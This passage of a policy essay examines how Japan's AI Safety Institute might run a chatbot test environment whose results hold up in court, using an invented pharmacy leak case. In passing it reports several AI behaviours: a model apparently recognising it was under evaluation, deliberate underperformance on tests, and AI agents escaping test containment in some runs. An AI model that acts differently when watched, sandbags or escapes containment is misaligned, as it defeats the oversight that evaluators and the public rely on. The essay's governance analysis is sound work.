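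*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess whether a model's behaviour matched its developer's intentions, because the model appeared to recognise that it was being evaluated. Li and colleagues recommend reporting a test's safety results together with how recognisable the test is. The pharmacy chain could remove personal details from real conversations, mix them with its test conversations, and ask the model to tell them apart. If it can, the engineers could rewrite the test questions in the style of real customers, with typing errors and changes of subject, and send them through the ordinary chat window.

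### An update and a leak

In this invented case, the pharmacy chain tests its chatbot in March by running 60 scenarios, 20 times each, in which strangers ask for somebody else's prescriptions. Four scenarios produce leaks. The engineers add an instruction that the chatbot may discuss prescriptions only after the customer has entered a code, and a retest on 17 March produces no leaks. One engineer suggests locking the database until the customer enters the code, but a manager postpones this to save money. The chatbot goes live in April.

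On Friday 5 June, the supplier emails the chain that it will replace the model on Monday. The chain's own rules require a retest within two working days of such a change. The engineer in charge is on holiday, and nobody else runs the retest. On 19 June, a stranger tells the chatbot that he is a customer's husband and has lost the code, and the chatbot lists her prescriptions. The customer sues, and the chain then runs the March scenarios on the new model. Of the 60 scenarios, 9 produce leaks.

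If the chain has kept only a line saying "Privacy: 98 out of 100, March", its lawyer can argue that the chain tested the chatbot before launch and that it did well. The customer's lawyer will reply that nobody can tell whether the test included any questions about prescriptions, and that the chain had changed models by the day of the leak. But without the old questions, she will also find it hard to prove that a retest in June would have revealed the fault.

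The full record gives both lawyers much more to work with.

| Entry in the record | How the chain's lawyer reads it | How the customer's lawyer reads it |
|---|---|---|
| The list of harms includes strangers asking for prescriptions | The chain thought about the right risk | The chain foresaw exactly this leak |
| Four scenarios leaked in March, and the engineers added an instruction | The chain found the fault and fixed it before launch | The chain knew that its chatbot could leak |
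| No leaks in 60 scenarios after the repair | The chatbot met a threshold set in advance | The true rate could still have been 4.9% |
| A manager postponed the database lock | The cheaper repair had passed its test | The chain saved money on a safeguard that would have worked with any model |
| The supplier gave notice, and nobody retested | The chain had a sensible rule, and one person was away | The chain broke its own rule and was nine days late |
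| Nine scenarios leaked on the new model | The fault came with the update, so the March result was sound | A retest on time would have found the fault before the customer suffered any harm |

The last entry is probably the most damaging. Nine scenarios changed from pass to fail and none from fail to pass (p = 0.004), so chance is a poor explanation. The customer's lawyer can now connect the missed retest to the leak, which would have been very difficult with only the March score. In this case, the chain would have been better off in court with poorer records, although good records would also have made it easier for a colleague to notice the missed retest.

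Suppose instead that the chain retests on 9 June, using the old scenarios and 40 new ones, and has people check the judge's verdicts on the new model. It finds leaks in nine scenarios, switches off all discussion of prescriptions that afternoon, and turns it back on only after installing the database lock. On 19 June, a stranger still gets hold of the customer's prescriptions, through an unknown flaw in the lock. Her lawyer can argue that the chain should have tested the lock more thoroughly, but the chain's lawyer can show what the chain looked for after the update, what it found, and how quickly it acted. With only the March score, the chain would have struggled to prove any of that.

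## Running the environment: independence, secrecy, updates and responsibility

The pharmacy chain can keep excellent records and still have weak evidence if its supplier helped to write the questions, if other companies have trained their models on those questions, or if the version it used left out the risk that mattered. J-AISI controls these things and the chain does not, so J-AISI's decisions about running the environment affect how far a judge or a customer can trust any result.

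### Who writes the tests

The task force includes AI suppliers and companies that sell evaluation tools, such as Citadel AI. These members know how AI systems fail, and without them the questions would probably be naive. But suppliers benefit from tests that their models already pass, and sellers of evaluation tools benefit from tests that are hard to run without help.

This matters even when everyone acts in good faith. Say a stranger asks the pharmacy's chatbot whether a certain woman is a customer, and the chatbot confirms that she is but refuses to list her prescriptions. A supplier might call this a pass because no medical details were disclosed, while a woman hiding from a violent husband would consider it a serious failure.

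J-AISI's benchmark project, JAI-Trust, faces the same difficulty. In J-AISI's overview of the project, its leader, Satoshi Sekine, calls judging one's own model difficult or even dishonest. He wants companies, universities and public bodies to write the tests together. But company staff lead at least half of the ten working groups, and no consumer or patient group leads any. Most participants are unpaid volunteers, and a large company can lend an engineer for a few days a month much more easily than a patients' charity can.

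J-AISI presents itself as a neutral "public third party", but it has interests to declare. Its own introduction says its director is also an executive of SOMPO Holdings, an insurance group. It signed a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic in October 2025. Under its plans from May 2026, it will give technical support for any rules the government decides to make, besides writing benchmarks and testing AI itself. These facts don't prove bias, and Japan is short of AI experts, but a lawyer for an injured customer would certainly ask about them.

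An organisation that chooses its own measures can do well on all of them without learning whether its system works. Ho and colleagues describe a US Department of Homeland Security system that flags suspicious travellers and cargo. The department reported beating every target, including those for uptime and the value of narcotics seized, but it had no measure of accuracy or false alarms.

The cheapest remedy is to publish more. J-AISI could release minutes of the task force's meetings that record members' doubts, as METI's study group on AI liability did. It could also publish each member's commercial interests and the reasons for rejecting a proposed question. Finally, it could pay for seats for patients' groups, consumer lawyers and others who speak for people an AI system might harm.

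A stronger option is for companies to propose questions and report failures they have seen, while a panel with no stake in the products decides which questions to include and which failures to treat as absolute prohibitions. This would be slower because outside members need time to learn the subject. The delay is probably worth accepting for prohibitions and thresholds, but not for the wording of every question.

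### Public and hidden questions

Hiding the questions would stop developers from training on them, but outsiders would then have to take J-AISI's word that the questions were fair. As of May 2026, the JAI-Trust group designing a testing platform had not decided whether preventing such training mattered more than letting outsiders check the questions. The group's slides compare four designs.

| Design | Main advantage | Main drawback |
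|---|---|---|
| The company downloads the questions and the tool | Anyone can inspect the test | Developers can train on the questions, and nobody collects the results |
| The company uploads its model to a test server | The operator can easily compare models | The server needs a lot of computing power, and companies can't upload models they only rent |
| The test server connects to the company's AI | The operator controls the process | The company has to set up a server, and it can still see the questions |
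| The company's software fetches questions from the test server and returns the answers | The operator keeps the full question set and collects the results | Outsiders can't easily check the method |

The present Japanese tool uses the first design. The group chose the last design for its prototype and tried it on two small models. The server sends each question only after receiving the answer to the previous one, and it mixes in dummy questions that don't count.

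This protects the questions less than it may seem to, because each one still passes through the company's computer. If the server draws 100 questions at random from a pool of 1,000, a company that saves them will have seen a share of

1 − (1 − 100/1,000)ʳ

after r runs, which is 65% after ten runs and 88% after twenty. The dummies don't help much against a company that simply trains on everything it receives. Limiting each company to two official runs a year would help more, since it would then see only 19% of an unchanged pool in a year.

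Keeping the questions secret also makes the results harder to check in court. If the pharmacy chain relies on a good result, the customer's lawyer will want to know whether the test included strangers asking for prescriptions. J-AISI could let a court-appointed expert read the questions in confidence, but the customer would have to accept that expert's word.

A mixed design avoids some of these problems. *「生成AIの安全性ベンチマークをAll Japan/One Teamで構築するプロジェクト」ご紹介とお誘い* (Sekine, 2025), a slide presentation inviting people to join the project, proposes publishing the training data and keeping the evaluation data secret on the platform. It also describes AnswerCarefully, an earlier Japanese dataset with 1,464 items for development and 336 for evaluation. Both parts of that dataset were published, so its evaluation items aren't secret even though they are separate from the development items.

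J-AISI could combine this with rotation. It might keep 900 hidden questions, and each year retire 300, publish them and write 300 new ones. Engineers would get a growing public set to practise on, and outsiders could check every hidden question within three years. J-AISI could use the 600 that remained to see whether the new ones were harder. But people would have to write 300 good questions a year, and one member of the platform group noted that it was already badly short of staff.

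### What an old result means

The tool appears to have fallen behind J-AISI's evaluation guide, although J-AISI had scheduled a second version of the tool for the first half of 2026. A company that ran the supplied questions in August 2026 may therefore have tested against a version of the guide that J-AISI had already replaced.

The companies on the task force asked for notes on each change, clear version numbers and a predictable update schedule. The platform group wants to treat every result as a snapshot, and a member suggested disclosing which AI judge marked it and when. Both ideas would help a court, which has to assess a company's care by what people knew at the time. If the pharmacy chain tested in May 2026 with the current version, nobody should blame it for leaving out the agent risks that J-AISI added in July. But if its chatbot had since started to cancel prescriptions by itself,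 the chain would find it harder to explain why it still hadn't tested for those risks a year later.

A result and any legal protection based on it should lapse after a year or after a significant change to the system. The result could also expire three months after J-AISI adds a risk relevant to the system.

The company could no longer present an expired result as current, but could still use it to show what it had done at the time. J-AISI should keep a public archive of every version, except for questions still in secret use, so that people can check years later what a score of 95 meant.

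J-AISI should announce changes to the environment itself, in one place and in advance, unless a fault is urgent. It should also test a fixed group of systems on both the old and new versions. If the pharmacy's score falls from 95 to 88 and the scores of ten unchanged systems fall by six points on average, most of the pharmacy's decline probably comes from the harder test.

Thresholds need particular care because public bodies sometimes relax targets they have missed. Ho and colleagues mention that the US Social Security Administration aimed for an average processing time of 164 days in 2023 but took 218. It then set its 2025 target at 215 days. There may be good reasons for such a change, but an agency that relaxes a safety threshold should publish them and should not apply the new threshold to old results.

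All this assumes that somebody will still be running the environment. Sekine called continuity very important but had no settled plan for the benchmark project after March 2027. A US federal office that had completed more than 120 evaluations for other agencies since 2015 no longer exists. A second public body should probably hold a copy of J-AISI's archive.

### Preventing falsified results

A company that runs the tool itself can cheat in many ways. For example, it can connect a more cautious chatbot than the one it sells, tick checklist items it hasn't met, or change the scoring. J-AISI released the code under the Apache License 2.0, which lets anyone modify it. A company has to mark the files it changed if it distributes the modified version, but not if it only uses that version privately.

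The simplest trick is to repeat the test and keep the best result. A chatbot that completes the privacy test without a leak only 20% of the time has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of at least one clean result in ten runs, and every answer in that clean record would be genuine.

Registration would make this trick visible. The company would get a number from J-AISI before each official run and would have to account for every number it received. Engineers could still experiment without registering as often as they liked, because a tool that reported every failed experiment would drive away the engineers it is meant to help. The company couldn't present those unregistered runs as official results.

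Signed logs would make later changes to the record detectable. The tool would compute a short code, called a hash, from each entry and the previous hash, so changing any entry would alter every hash after it. At the end of the run, the company would send the last hash to J-AISI, which would sign and date it. J-AISI wouldn't see any questions or answers, but a court could later check that the log hadn't changed since the signing. The signature can't show that the log was accurate to begin with, or which chatbot gave the answers.

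Someone therefore has to repeat part of the test. If a company has altered 10% of the verdicts in its log, a tester who re-marks 30 randomly chosen answers has a 96% chance of finding at least one altered verdict. To detect whether the company tested a different chatbot from the one customers use, the tester has to question the customers' version.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to run such checks with fewer questions. Exam boards use item response theory to work out how difficult each question is and how well it separates strong candidates from weak ones. The researchers applied it to eight safety benchmarks and 192 language models. For several benchmarks, about ten questions, each chosen based on the earlier answers, were enough to estimate the full score. A test this short would also reveal fewer of the hidden questions. The method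 could also detect when someone had changed the model behind an interface and when a model was deliberately underperforming in a naive way, but the researchers don't claim that it catches skilled deception.

Outside testers can help, depending on who chooses and pays them. Ho and colleagues cite a field experiment by Duflo and other economists in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired their own pollution auditors. These auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true levels were higher. The economists randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. The assigned auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

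Accreditation like Singapore's doesn't solve this problem, because a competent tester may still want to keep a client. For results that companies want to show to outsiders, Japan could follow the Gujarat model, assigning accredited testers by lot and paying them from pooled fees. Testing every small shop's chatbot this way would cost too much, so the model makes most sense where a mistake could seriously hurt someone.

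### When the test itself is wrong

Suppose J-AISI wrote a faulty policy for one of its questions, so the AI judge passed chatbots that revealed prescriptions to anyone claiming to be a spouse. The pharmacy chain relied on the result, and a customer was harmed. The chain would still have to answer to the customer, and a court might well ask why a pharmacy hadn't noticed the mistake. But could the chain or the customer also claim against the state?

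The Apache licence provides the software without warranty and excludes most liability. This may prevent the chain from suing, since it accepted the licence, but the customer never agreed to it. Article 1 of Japan's State Redress Act requires the state or another public body to pay if an official exercising public authority unlawfully harms someone, intentionally or negligently. It isn't clear that publishing free software counts as exercising public authority. The customer would also have to show that officials had been careless and that a correct question would have prevented the leak. Deciding whom to sue could also be difficult, because J-AISI's secretariat is part of IPA while a dozen ministries and agencies take part in its work.

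The state takes a bigger risk if it publishes findings about named products. In 1996, Japan's health ministry announced that radish sprouts might have caused a mass outbreak of food poisoning, and sales collapsed. In 2003, the Tokyo High Court ordered the state to compensate growers because the ministry had publicised an inconclusive finding in a misleading way. An official who announced that a chatbot "may be unsafe" after a few odd answers could cause similar damage. The JAI-Trust platform group worried that naming models could promote one company's business or obstruct another's, and considered publishing only the spread of scores.

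J-AISI can't avoid every mistake, so it needs a way to correct them. Registered runs would help here too, because J-AISI would know which companies had used a faulty question and could tell them. The companies could then re-mark their stored answers without running the test again. J-AISI should publish the error and its date, since a company that ignored the notice would look much more careless than one that had relied on the question before anyone knew it was faulty.

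Companies also need a way to appeal if J-AISI or an assigned tester gives the verdict. People could first re-mark the disputed answers without seeing the original marks. If the company still objected, a small panel that excludes competitors could read the hidden questions and decide within a fixed time, perhaps 30 days. Customers and rivals should be able to challenge a good result as well, or the panel will only hear complaints that tests are too strict.

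### Confidential results and public claims

Companies will want to know who can see their data before they send any to a public server. J-AISI acknowledges that its partner organisations have different information management policies, so it would need one common rule on who may read a company's answers, whether other ministries can have them, and what happens if a court asks for them.

The platform's designers planned to delete the data from each test session after a set period. This reduces the damage if someone breaks into the server, but it could destroy evidence that a company or an injured customer later needs. The server could give the company a signed copy before deleting its own. If a customer has already complained, the company should be able to ask J-AISI to keep the data, and a court should be able to order it.

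Companies must not be able to use secrecy to hide false advertising. The Apache licence gives companies no general permission to use J-AISI's name as a mark of approval, so J-AISI could require any advertisement that mentions a result to include the run's registration number. Anyone could then look up the product, the version and date of the test, who ran it, and whether the result had expired. The register wouldn't need to show the score, but a company that advertised its score should have to publish its failures too.

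### Using a Japanese result abroad

The international network of AI institutes has ten members, including Japan, the United States, Britain, the EU and Singapore. J-AISI leads the network's joint-testing track, which has included an exercise on how to evaluate language models across languages. In July 2026 the members met in Seoul as the network completed its first guidance on best practice, according to the UK AISI blog post *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

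Countries can agree on good methods much more easily than they can accept each other's results. J-AISI has compared its guidelines with American ones, which helps a company see where the requirements overlap. For a foreign customer to rely on a Japanese result, the two countries would also need similar tests and similar rules for testers. Even then, a chatbot that keeps prescriptions confidential in Japanese might reveal them in English, and foreign law might protect different information.

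A Singaporean hospital could sensibly accept the Japanese record without accepting the verdict. An accredited tester there could check the signed log, repeat a sample of the questions in English, and add tests for local law. The pharmacy's supplier would save some work, and the hospital wouldn't have to trust a score from an unfamiliar system. Institutes could also hold joint exercises in which they all mark the same answers. If they often disagreed, it would be premature to recognise each other's results.

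### When the state hosts the test

Test environments at AI companies and public institutes failed to contain AI agents in 2026. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes one exercise in which this happened in 10 of 122 runs. A state that hosts such tests therefore has to treat the test itself as a source of danger.

J-AISI's present tool runs on companies' own computers, which keeps most of this risk away from the state, but the planned facility for testing advanced AI would expose the state to it. J-AISI should give agents there no internet access unless a test needs it, use invented data and accounts, and have people outside the testing team monitor the runs, with the power to stop them. It should also decide before the first test who will tell outsiders about an escape and who will compensate them. If an agent did get out and harm someone, J-AISI might have to show a court its records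 of what it had foreseen, tested and fixed.
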